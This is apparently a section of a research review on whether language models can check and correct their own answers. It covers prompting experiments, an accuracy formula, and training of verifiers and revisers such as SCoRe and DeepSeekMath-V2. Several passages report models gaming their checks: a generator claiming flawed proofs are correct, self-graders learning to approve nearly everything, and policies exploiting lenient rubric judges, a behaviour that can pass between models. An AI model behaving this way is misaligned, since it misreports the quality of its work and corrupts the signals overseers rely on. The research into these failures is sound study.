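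The wording of the review request affected accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, was given three different requests. When asked to "verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a loss of one question in 200. When asked to report any serious problems, its accuracy fell to 88.0% after one round. None of the three requests raised accuracy on GSM8K or on the other test used.

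Self-correction also uses several model calls per question, so a fair comparison gives other methods the same number of calls. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticise each other's answers. After two rounds and nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%. They didn't compare voting directly with the three-step prompt, but a vote among three answers raised accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%. One round of the three-step prompt, which also takes three calls, slightly lowered accuracy in a later version of GPT-3.5.

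Part of Self-Refine's reported success came from a vague first prompt. One of its tasks was to write sentences containing 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't make clear that all of them had to appear, but in the feedback step the model had to identify which were missing. The Self-Refine paper reported that revision raised concept coverage from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% on its first attempt, and revision reduced this to 75.1%.

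### Why checking can make a good model worse

Each round of self-correction repairs some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe the balance with two probabilities. CL is the chance that the model keeps a right answer, and CS is the chance that it turns a wrong answer into a right one. Then

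new accuracy = accuracy × CL + (1 − accuracy) × CS

If CL and CS stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards the level at which the model spoils as many answers as it repairs:

ceiling = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

The distance to this level shrinks by the factor CL − CS in each round. The starting accuracy affects how long the process takes but not the final accuracy. So "ceiling" is slightly misleading, because a model that starts above it will fall towards it.

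That may be what happened to GPT-4 on GSM8K. Suppose it repaired a fifth of its wrong answers, so that CS = 0.2. Since accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% in one round, CL would be 0.949. With these values the formula gives 88.5% after the second round, close to the 89.0% that Huang and colleagues measured, and a ceiling of about 80%. The value of CS is a guess, and GPT-4's nine initial wrong answers are too few to estimate it well.

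Raising CL to 0.99 increases the ceiling to 95%, still slightly below GPT-4's starting accuracy. GPT-4 would change about two of its 191 right answers to wrong ones and correct about two of its nine wrong answers. A model that is nearly always right has few errors to fix and many right answers it could lose, so a review helps only if the model almost never abandons a right answer.

In the next table, a weaker model starts at 60%, with CS = 0.2 throughout. The last column has CL = 1, which oracle labels guarantee.

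| Rounds | CL = 0.949 | CL = 0.99 | CL = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 64.9% | 67.4% | 68.0% |
| 2 | 68.6% | 73.2% | 74.4% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 84.4% | 86.9% |
| 10 | 78.6% | 91.9% | 95.7% |
| Ceiling | 79.7% | 95.2% | 100% |

In the last column, each round leaves four in five wrong answers uncorrected, so accuracy after two rounds is 1 − 0.8² × 0.4 = 0.744.

A model that fixes only one in five of its errors each round appears to approach 100% accuracy when it has labels. If it has no labels and also loses 5% of its right answers each round, its accuracy stays below 80%.

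Yang and colleagues tested the formula over five rounds on eight models and eight sets of questions, and a curve calculated from a single round fitted the later rounds well. Their prompt asked the question again. The assumption that CS stays constant is doubtful when questions vary in difficulty, because the model corrects the easy errors first, leaving harder ones.

### Plans, colourings and the number 24

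In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati of Arizona State University tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. A short program can check the answers. GPT-4 proposed a plan, then judged it in response to a separate prompt. Any criticism went into the next attempt, until GPT-4 approved a plan or 15 rounds had passed. GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 problems in one attempt, 55 with this loop, and 88 when a sound checker called VAL replaced it as the judge.

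The self-checking loop ended with a wrong plan 45 times, and the judge had approved 38 of those plans (84%). That figure overstates how often GPT-4 approved wrong plans, because the loop ends as soon as the judge approves one. When Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 500 plans once each, it approved 18.6% of the wrong ones. Even at that rate, if the model proposed 15 wrong plans in a loop and each verdict were independent, the judge would have a 95% chance of approving at least one.

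In graph colouring, GPT-4 made the opposite mistake and rejected correct answers. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, gave it 100 small networks to colour. It solved 16 when it had a single attempt at each, but only one when it criticised its own answers. In 40 of the self-criticism runs it produced a correct colouring at some point, but it never recognised one. In 39 of these it objected to clashes that didn't exist. The other run counted as a success only because the correct colouring came in the last round.

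The later study by Stechly and colleagues added a disguised version of Blocksworld, in which the actions have misleading names, and the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. For example, 1, 3, 4 and 6 can be combined as 6 ÷ (1 − 3/4). The ranges in the table cover different amounts of feedback from the sound checker.

| Task | One attempt | Self-checking loop | Loop with sound checker | 15 separate tries, sound checker | Wrong answers GPT-4 passed | Right answers GPT-4 rejected |
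|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36–38% | 28% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 34–38% | 40% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60–87% | 68% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 6–10% | 9% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

GPT-4 rejected almost every colouring, so its low false-pass rate on that task is not evidence of skill. It passed 4.2% of the right colourings and 6.5% of the wrong ones, so a colouring it approved was slightly less likely to be right than colourings overall. GPT-4 did have some ability to judge plans in ordinary Blocksworld, where its approval multiplied the odds that a plan was right by about 4.6.

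The Game of 24 result is harder to explain. The loop did worse than a single attempt, even though GPT-4 passed right answers almost eight times as often as wrong ones. One reason may be that the loop used 100 of the harder puzzles, while the test of judgement also included easier ones. Stechly and colleagues also found many errors in GPT-4's criticisms, which may have misled its next attempts. Sometimes it worked out that an expression equalled 24 but still marked it wrong.

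The paper concludes that most of the benefit of a sound checker comes from having more attempts, and that the content of its feedback matters little. The colouring results support this, because 15 separate attempts did as well as any feedback loop. The Blocksworld results fit less well, because GPT-4 solved 60% of problems when the checker reported only that a plan was wrong, and 87% when it also identified the first error.

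These loops also show the weakness in Yang and colleagues' formula. With a sound checker, CL equals 1, so the formula predicts that accuracy will keep rising towards 100%. If each of 15 retries at colouring had succeeded as often as the first attempt did, accuracy would have reached 94%. It stopped near 40%, which suggests that GPT-4 could colour some of the networks fairly easily but almost never succeeded on others.

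### Finding a mistake and repairing it

A model that fails to correct itself may have missed the mistake, or found it but been unable to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by PaLM 2, a Google model, to simple tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. In one solution, PaLM 2 correctly compares the first letters of four words but then leaves "hypochlorite" out of the ordering. The model being tested must name the first wrong step or recognise that there isn't one.

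GPT-4 scored 52.9% at finding mistakes, the highest of the five models Tyen and colleagues tested. Since PaLM 2 wrote the solutions, this score measures how well GPT-4 found another model's errors. People without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were in the four tasks they annotated, so the answers were not subjective. When the researchers gave models the location of the mistake, performance improved on all five tasks. But the location also reveals that there is a mistake, so it works partly like an oracle label.

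The score also depended heavily on the prompt. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, GPT-4 located 65% of mistakes when it judged each step immediately and 91% when it reasoned about each step first. On logical deduction, the same change reduced its score from 68% to 10%. Tyen and colleagues suggest that longer checks give a model more opportunities to report a mistake where there is none. If so, more reasoning during a check isn't always better, and results from one prompt can't show how well GPT-4 finds mistakes in general.

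GPT-4 also struggled to correct errors on harder problems. In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, An, Ma and colleagues (2023) gave it only wrong solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. They included four worked examples in the prompt and asked GPT-4 to identify the wrong step, explain the error and continue correctly from there. GPT-4 reached the right answer for 217 of 2,696 of its own wrong solutions (8.0%), compared with 26.9% of those by GPT-3.5 and 37.5% of those by LLaMA-2-70B, a weaker open model.

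An and colleagues caution that GPT-4's apparent blindness to its own mistakes may reflect harder questions. LLaMA-2-70B fails many questions that GPT-4 can answer easily, and GPT-4 can repair those solutions by solving the problem itself. GPT-4's own errors come from questions it has already failed at least once. Separating blindness from difficulty would require a comparison on the same questions, and ideally the same errors.

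### Inability or a poor prompt?

Tsui made that comparison by planting the same error in the model's reply or in the user's message. In one example, the error is that 1 + 1 = 3. The measure of the "blind spot" is

blind spot = 1 − (correction rate for own errors / correction rate for user's errors)

Tsui found that 14 open models were, on average, about 65% less likely to correct an error in their own reply than the same error in a user's message. With a gap, or blind spot, of this size, a model that corrects 80% of the errors in a user's message would correct only 28% of them in its own reply. The blind spot was smaller in two Anthropic models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. In two small open models, Tsui also found a pattern of internal activity that differed depending on whose message contained the error. Artificially changing this pattern made the models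 correct more of the errors in their own replies, so they evidently already had the knowledge needed for these corrections.

The word "Wait" removed most of the blind spot, but it is less clear that it would help in practice. Every item in the test contains an error, so anything that makes a model doubt itself can raise its score. The test doesn't measure how many right answers the same doubt would make wrong, and Huang and colleagues' results for the "find problems" prompt show that there can be many. The models also missed most of their natural mistakes when Tsui attributed them to a user, so the blind spot explains only part of the failure.

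Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, blame the prompts directly. They argue that a request to find problems implies that there are some. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 first answers that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. Asked to find problems, it notes that snakes live in other places too, and switches to "tropical forest". Asked neutrally to verify the answer, it keeps "field". They also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. These are average accuracies across their tests, in percent:

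| Model | Before review | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.1 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 62.1 | 71.8 | 74.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 56.1 |

The neutral prompt removed the harm but raised accuracy by only about one point. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 went from 75.92% to 76.00%, a net gain of one question in 1,221. A model could nearly match these results by almost never changing its answer. So the two papers' results are fairly similar, although their titles contradict each other. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by half a point with Huang and colleagues' mildest prompt and rose by half a point with Liu and colleagues' neutral prompt.

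Prompts that explain how to check have a much larger effect. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) also used Blocksworld, with models from October 2024. The prompt gave instructions for checking each action in a plan: look up the conditions the action requires, verify that they hold, and write out where all the blocks are afterwards. In one example, the model finds at the ninth step that it can't pick up a block because another block is on top of it.

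With these instructions, up to ten rounds of self-criticism raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on 1,000 problems from 55.7% to 79.5%. When the prompt only asked the model to verify the plan by a chain of thought, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 57.5%. A researcher who had tried only the shorter prompt would have concluded that the model could hardly correct itself. With the detailed prompt, GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, went from 42.8% to 64.2% on somewhat smaller problems.

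They also tried the older critique templates of Stechly and colleagues on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With the problems described in ordinary English, accuracy rose from 18.5% to 19.2%, or from 20.3% to 29.7% with a chain of thought. This suggests that the earlier prompts had hidden some ability, but false passes remained the most frequent error. Planning is also a favourable case, because the rules are explicit and the model can follow a fixed procedure to check each step. Common-sense questions have no such list of conditions to check.

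Newer models seem to need less help. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) repeated the error-finding test of Tyen and colleagues with reasoning models and reported an emerging ability to identify errors. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) introduced CorrectBench, which tests self-correction in common sense, mathematics and programming. It found that newer models increasingly correct themselves, and that DeepSeek-R1 improved consistently over repeated rounds even though its initial accuracy was high. The gains shrank in longer chains of correction, as the formula of Yang and colleagues predicts. However, some of the methods in CorrectBench use web searches, so not all of its results are evidence of intrinsic correction.

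A prompt can reveal an ability that a model already has, but it doesn't change the model's parameters. The failures of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are good evidence that ordinary requests to "check your answer" were unreliable in 2023, but weak evidence of a fixed limit on self-verification, because prompting experiments don't test what a model could do with different training.

The prompt could have tested GPT-4's failure at graph colouring more rigorously by telling the model to copy out each link in the network, look up the colours of the two nodes it joins, and give a verdict only at the end. The networks had about 24 links on average, so the whole check would have fitted on a page. Bohnet and colleagues' results suggest that this prompt would have reduced the false rejections, but they tested neither graph colouring nor GPT-4.

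## Training models to judge their own answers

Training tests the engineering view more directly than prompting does, because only training changes a model's parameters. If models can only retrieve their verdicts, as Kambhampati and colleagues argue, training them to judge answers should help little on problems unlike the training examples.

### Early verifiers

Within a year and a half of GPT-3's release, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3 models to check solutions to math problems. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) wrote that models of this kind "have no mechanism to correct their own errors", and added a second model to judge the first. They trained one GPT-3 model to solve the school math problems in GSM8K and had it write 100 solutions to each training problem. A program labelled a solution right if its final answer matched the answer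 key. Another GPT-3 model learned from these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is right. For each new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions, and the software returned the one with the highest estimate. Adding the second model helped about as much as making the first 30 times larger.

GPT-3's architecture therefore did not prevent a model from judging school arithmetic usefully. But a large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suspect that the verifier often relied on rough signs of a good solution instead of checking it.

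They also extrapolated that, without verifiers, a model would need about 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has. The trend proved badly misleading. Two years later GPT-4 solved 95.5% of a sample of the problems, and nobody has trained a model anywhere near that size.

*Learning to Check* (2024) describes a single model trained to solve problems, check solutions and correct them. The researchers trained LLaMA-2-13B, an open model, on worked examples of checks, most of them written by GPT-4. They tested it on 200 solutions they had marked by hand, half of them wrong. Before training, the model passed 69% of the right solutions and 51% of the wrong ones. After training, it passed 80% of the right ones and 17% of the wrong ones, so a pass multiplied the odds that a solution was right by 4.7 instead of 1.35. A version trained to give its verdict at once,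 without reasoning about each step, also passed 17% of the wrong solutions but only 61% of the right ones.

### Learning to revise

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its own answers. The model answered a competition problem, was told that there might be an error, and answered again. The researchers used the answer key to train the model, but not to guide its revisions in the test.

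| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Right turned wrong | Wrong turned right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| Imitating its own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 19.6% | 5.4% |
| Imitating pairs of a wrong and a right answer | 52.4% | 54.2% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| The same, plus pairs of two right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a bonus for progress | 60.0% | 64.4% | 1.4% | 5.8% |

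Training models to imitate corrections failed in two ways. A model trained on a fixed collection of old mistakes got better at correcting those, but worse at correcting the mistakes it made after training. When the training data also included pairs in which both the first and second answers were right, the model learned to leave its answers unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded the second answer also taught the model to leave its answers unchanged, because a model can get the full reward by answering correctly the first time and repeating that answer.

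The method in the last row, called SCoRe, has two stages. The first trains the second answer while holding the first close to what the original model would have written, so that the model gets practice at changing its mind. The second stage trains both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

bonus = α × (second answer's score − first answer's score)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If α is 2, for instance, correcting a wrong answer earns 3 points, keeping a right one earns 1, and making a right one wrong loses 2.

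Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The model kept 98% of its right answers after training, up from 70% before, while the share of wrong answers it corrected rose only from about 10% to 14.5%. Under the formula of Yang and colleagues, these changes raise the accuracy that repeated revision approaches from 24% to 86%. Those two figures are extrapolations, since Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of revision.

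The headline comparison, an 11-point loss turned into a 4-point gain, somewhat overstates the training's effect. The instruction hints at an error, a fault Liu and colleagues found in earlier prompts, and the untrained model lost only one point with the Self-Refine prompt. A model trained only to answer well the first time scored 61.8% in one attempt, 2.6 points below what the model trained to revise achieved. When the first-attempt model revised its answers, its score fell to 59.4%, so getting better at solving problems had not taught it when to keep an answer.

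### Rewarding only the verdict

Chen and colleagues separated the two skills completely. They gave one copy of a model rewards for solving mathematical problems and another copy rewards only for judging its own solutions. Each round of the training in judgement has four steps:

1. The model writes eight answers to each problem.
2. A program labels each answer right or wrong by the answer key.
3. The software discards malformed answers and problems on which all eight answers failed, then selects equal numbers of right and wrong answers from varied problems.
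4. The model judges each selected answer and earns a reward if its verdict matches the label.

The next round uses answers from the updated model, so the model judges mistakes it still makes. This avoids the problem Kumar and colleagues had with mistakes from an earlier version of the model.

Step 3 matters because a model that sees mostly right answers can earn reward by always approving. In *Learning to Check*, a model trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, judged step by step, caught only 36% of wrong solutions. Even wrong solutions contain right steps, so most of the steps it saw were right. Another model, trained only on wrong solutions, caught 88% of them but rejected more than half of the right ones.

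Chen and colleagues then measured how accurately the models judged solutions to benchmark problems:

| Model size (parameters) | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

In the smallest model, learning to solve problems barely improved judgement, while learning to judge improved it a great deal. At 7 billion parameters, the two kinds of training differed by only 0.7 points. A larger model may pick up judgement from learning to solve, or the test may have left little room for improvement. The results cover only three sizes of one model family, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

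This test also used another model's solutions, so it shows that the models' judgement improved in general, not that they caught their own mistakes. More direct evidence shows a modest gain. After training, adding the 1.5-billion-parameter model's verdicts on its own answers to a majority vote among those answers raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.2% to 56.4%, or six problems in 500. Before training, adding its verdicts had lowered accuracy on one of the four tests by 3.6 points and barely changed it on the others.

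The more surprising result concerns solving. The 7-billion-parameter model that had earned rewards only for its verdicts solved 38.4% of problems across six tests, compared with 38.9% for the copy trained to solve, and it wrote about a quarter as much text. Alternating the two kinds of training gave 40.3%. Chen and colleagues think that a better judge knows when a check is worth making. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions, and the models trained to judge recovered from them more often. (These were planted mistakes, which Tsui found easier to correct than natural ones.)

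### DeepSeekMath-V2

An answer key can't show whether the reasoning behind an answer is sound. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), about 34% of 46,836 school-level solutions with the right final answer failed checks of their reasoning, mostly because of faulty arithmetic or inconsistent intermediate values. A proof may have no final answer to compare with a key.

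The Chinese company DeepSeek built a system for such problems. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 contest problems that call for a proof and had an earlier model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of them: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. A verifier then learned to list a proof's faults and give it a score, with the reward

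1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

A verifier can earn this reward without finding the real error. For example, a proof may deserve a score of 0 because it divides by a number that might be zero. If the verifier misses that, invents a gap in another line and gives the proof a 0, it still earns the full reward. Anyone who revised the proof on its advice would fix the wrong line.

To close the loophole, the mathematicians also scored the verifier's written analyses. Shao and colleagues used those scores to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the faults the verifier reports exist and whether they justify the score it gave the proof. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the same meta-verifier supplied both these ratings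 and part of the reward, so some of the rise may come from analyses that earn higher ratings without being better.

Next they trained a generator to write proofs. At first, when they asked it to prove something and assess the proof in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. So they made honest assessment part of its reward:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

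The verifier supplies the proof score. The assessment score is high if the generator's own score agrees with the verifier's and the faults it reports are real. If its written analysis gets full marks, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

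The generator always gets more reward for admitting that a proof is faulty than for claiming that it is correct, but much less than for a good proof, so it does best by finding and repairing faults before it finishes.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder for the verifier and for people to find, which threatened to close the generation–verification gap. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and several meta-verifications vote on whether each analysis that reports a fault is correct. If the vote upholds enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it upholds no reported fault, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases are sent to a person or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed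 well with expert judgement but give no figure.

For the hardest problems, one model both wrote and checked the proofs. It began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. The software kept the 64 proofs with the best average scores and selected eight analyses of each, preferably ones that reported faults. The model then wrote a revised proof from each pairing of a proof with one of its analyses. The process repeated until a proof passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds.

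Repeating the check helps only if the checks don't all miss the same faults. If each check has a 90% chance of missing a fault and the checks are independent, all 64 miss it about 0.1% of the time. If the model can't recognise the fault at all, 64 checks are no better than one. Requiring a proof to pass every check also makes false alarms a problem. If each check had a 2% chance of inventing a fault, a correct proof would pass all 64 only 27% of the time. Using the meta-verifier to reduce invented faults is therefore important for the search too.

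| Test | Who graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam 2024, a contest for undergraduates | Experts | 118 points of 120; the best human score was 90 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | Experts | Five of six problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Experts | Four of six solved, partial credit on another |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Experts | Ahead of Google's Deep Think on the basic half, behind or near it on the advanced half |
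| 91 problems of DeepSeek's own | The system's verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| IMO Shortlist 2024, 31 problems | The system's verifier | Proofs improved over repeated self-revision |

The last two results are weaker evidence because the generator was trained to satisfy the verifier that graded it. The contest results don't have this weakness, though solutions to those problems had been online for months and may have been in the training text. The most important finding for self-verification is that the system's verdicts agreed with the experts'. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified real faults in its own work. Shao and colleagues don't report how often a wrong proof passed all 64 checks, so the system's reliability remains unmeasured, but the results are strong evidence that a Transformer can learn to judge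 its own long arguments.

### Where the training signal comes from

These models learned to check answers with outside help. Cobbe, Kumar and Chen all used an answer key, and DeepSeek began with judgements from mathematicians. A defender of the fixed-limit view can therefore object that the models never taught themselves to check. But they needed no such help once trained, and mathematicians also learn to check proofs from other people's corrections. The objection is stronger for tasks where nobody can supply the first judgements. Several experiments from 2026 show how much outside help the training needs.

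Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, replaced expert criticism with reference solutions. A model that can't find the flaw in a solution often can when given a correct one, because it then only has to compare the two. The researchers had Qwen3-8B criticise solutions with the reference in view, and trained a copy to produce the same criticism without the reference. They trained the copy on criticism it generated itself, moving its probabilities towards those of the version that had the reference. Training it only to imitate finished examples didn't work.

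They used the trained copy to guide up to 20 rounds of revision on problems that Qwen3-8B rarely or never solved. On the easier of two sets of mathematical problems, accuracy after revision was 27.4%, compared with 20.6% with an untrained copy. Part of the benefit came from the criticism itself. When they replaced the copies' verdicts with correct ones, so that only the criticism could differ, the untrained copy's criticism added 5.2 points over a bare "incorrect", and the trained copy's added another 3.2. How much the content of feedback matters seems to depend on how good the feedback is, although Stechly and colleagues had concluded from GPT-4 that it matters little.

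Reference solutions were useful but not essential. Wu and Raghunathan also trained the solver in a loop with its own criticism, without reference solutions. They rewarded it only for correct final answers, so training still required an answer key. The accuracy of its first answers rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, close to the 31.2% it reached with the trained critic.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, trained Cohere's Command R7B to follow instructions such as "write exactly three bullet points, mention Paris and don't use the word *travel*". Another model turned each request into a checklist, and Command R7B graded its own responses item by item. Over 400 training steps, its score on a test whose rules a program can check exactly fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. It had learned to answer "yes" to nearly everything when grading. When the same parameters produce and grade the responses,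 the reward can rise because the responses get better or because the grading gets more lenient.

Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge prevented this, since its grading couldn't drift, but the score stayed at 73.8%. Self-grading helped only when Dash and colleagues added checks with known labels from outside the model, examples from the model's own recent work, and a penalty for saying "yes" to parts of responses that had failed overall. The score then reached 77.0%. With a larger outside model as judge, it reached 85.0%, and with exact rules, 88.9%. The comparison is rough because the self-graded runs lasted 100 steps instead of 500.

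*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) looks for a training signal in the task itself. The software picks a hidden value at random and sets up the task so that good work reveals it. In a simple example invented for this report, the software would pick one of five similar articles, have the model summarise it, and reward the summary if a reader who sees nothing else can tell which article it describes. This needs no answer key or judge because the software has a record of which article it picked. But a summary could identify the article and still get a date wrong, so the reward covers only part of what makes a summary good.

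### Learning to fool the verifier

A verifier's mistakes do more harm when its scores are used to train another model or search among that model's answers. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that with their smaller verifier, accuracy rose as they sampled up to 400 solutions, then fell as they sampled more. A larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the verifier scores too highly, and the software picks the solution with the highest score.

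Training makes the search more thorough, because the generator learns to produce whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this on open-ended medical and scientific questions. A model graded each response against a list of criteria, and three stronger models from different companies graded the same responses without affecting the training. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected.

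| Judge used in training | Subject | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 39% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 15–21% throughout | no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 19–28% throughout | no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria, but by the end of training, about two-thirds of the new credit it gave was wrong. A verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy after a model has trained against it. The most common error was giving credit when a response met only one part of a multi-part criterion. The strong judge made the same kinds of error about one-seventh as often.

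A better judge doesn't fix a bad list of criteria, either. Strong models that used the list preferred the responses of the model trained with the strong judge, but those that didn't use it preferred the original model's. The trained model had learned to cover more points, but its responses had become less factually accurate and less concise.

A checker's systematic mistakes do much more damage than its random ones, because a generator can't learn to exploit errors that follow no pattern. *Checking the Checkers* reports that models still learned, though sometimes more slowly, when researchers flipped the verdicts on up to 40% of the questions. One Llama model was an exception and collapsed at 30%. In another experiment, on software tests with a consistent leak, the training reward rose by 8.37 but the score on new problems rose by only 0.20. The paper also reports that exploitation can pass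 from one model to another. After researchers trained six models on examples of which 1.2% contained exploitation, two began exploiting their own checker within 100 further steps.

Because of such failures, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, ranks learned verifiers below tests that a program can run, and describes the verifiers' soundness as "empirical rather than guaranteed". DeepSeek tried to prevent these failures by repeatedly retraining the verifier on the generator's newest proofs and having a meta-verifier check the verifier's criticisms. The meta-verifier is also a learned model, so it could fail in the same way, but the experts' marks are evidence that it mostly didn't, at least for contest proofs.

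### Checks that change nothing

Training can also teach a model to write text that looks like checking. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied the reasoning of four open models on mathematical problems, using GPT-5 to classify each step. Often about a third of the steps were comments on the model's own reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, roughly half of those comments rechecked an earlier result, and 85–95% of the rechecks confirmed it. When Long and colleagues interrupted rechecks that seemed unnecessary based on past experience, the models wrote up to 20% less and stayed as accurate.

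A high rate of confirmation is good evidence that rechecking wastes computation, but weaker evidence that the model judges its steps poorly. If nine in ten of the steps a model rechecks are right, a perfect checker will confirm nine in ten. If a solution includes 30 rechecks and 10% of them find a real error, the model makes three corrections, any of which might change the final answer from wrong to right. To find out how good the checks are, researchers would need to count the wrong steps that a recheck approved.

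*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) looked at outcomes instead. DeepSeek-R1 often keeps checking after reaching an answer, and in this study those late checks fixed only five failed answers, all by correcting the format. R1 may have caught its easier mistakes earlier in its reasoning, as Lu and colleagues suggest for newer models in general. It also learned mainly from rewards for correct final answers, so it is closer to the models that Chen and colleagues trained to solve problems than to those they trained to judge answers.

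Training a model to check its own work can improve its accuracy. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) trained very small Transformers to judge each step of puzzles such as Sudoku and try again after rejecting a step. This improved accuracy as long as the models rarely rejected correct steps. The same condition determined whether revision helped GPT-4 and Gemini. The smallest models, with a million parameters, still failed on hard Sudokus.

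### Does the skill carry over?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, where solutions have explicit steps and researchers can get labels easily. Chen and colleagues leave open whether their results hold in other subjects or in models with more than 7 billion parameters.

Some results carry over to related tasks. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro to revise its programs on one set of coding problems and tested it on another, where revision raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%. Revision raised the untrained model's accuracy by three points. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, a model trained only on school maths problems whose solutions had passed checks of their reasoning improved from 45.5% to 51.2% on the harder MATH-500. Training on unfiltered solutions lowered its score to 41.4%. But these scores measure how well the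 model solves problems rather than how well it judges its answers, and both sets of problems are in mathematics.

The training method has also worked in the sciences. Wu and Raghunathan repeated their procedure on questions from biology, chemistry, physics and materials science, again choosing ones that Qwen3-8B found hard:

| Questions | No checking | Untrained copy checks | Trained copy checks |
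|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved in the selection trials | 1.5% | 2.1% | 21.0% |
| Solved less than a fifth of the time | 11.5% | 11.4% | 42.4% |

With the trained checker, the small model also beat Qwen3-235B, which is about 30 times larger but had only one attempt at each question. This large effect shows that the training method works in a subject other than mathematics. But the checker had first been trained on science questions, so the experiment doesn't show that a checker trained in mathematics can judge chemistry.

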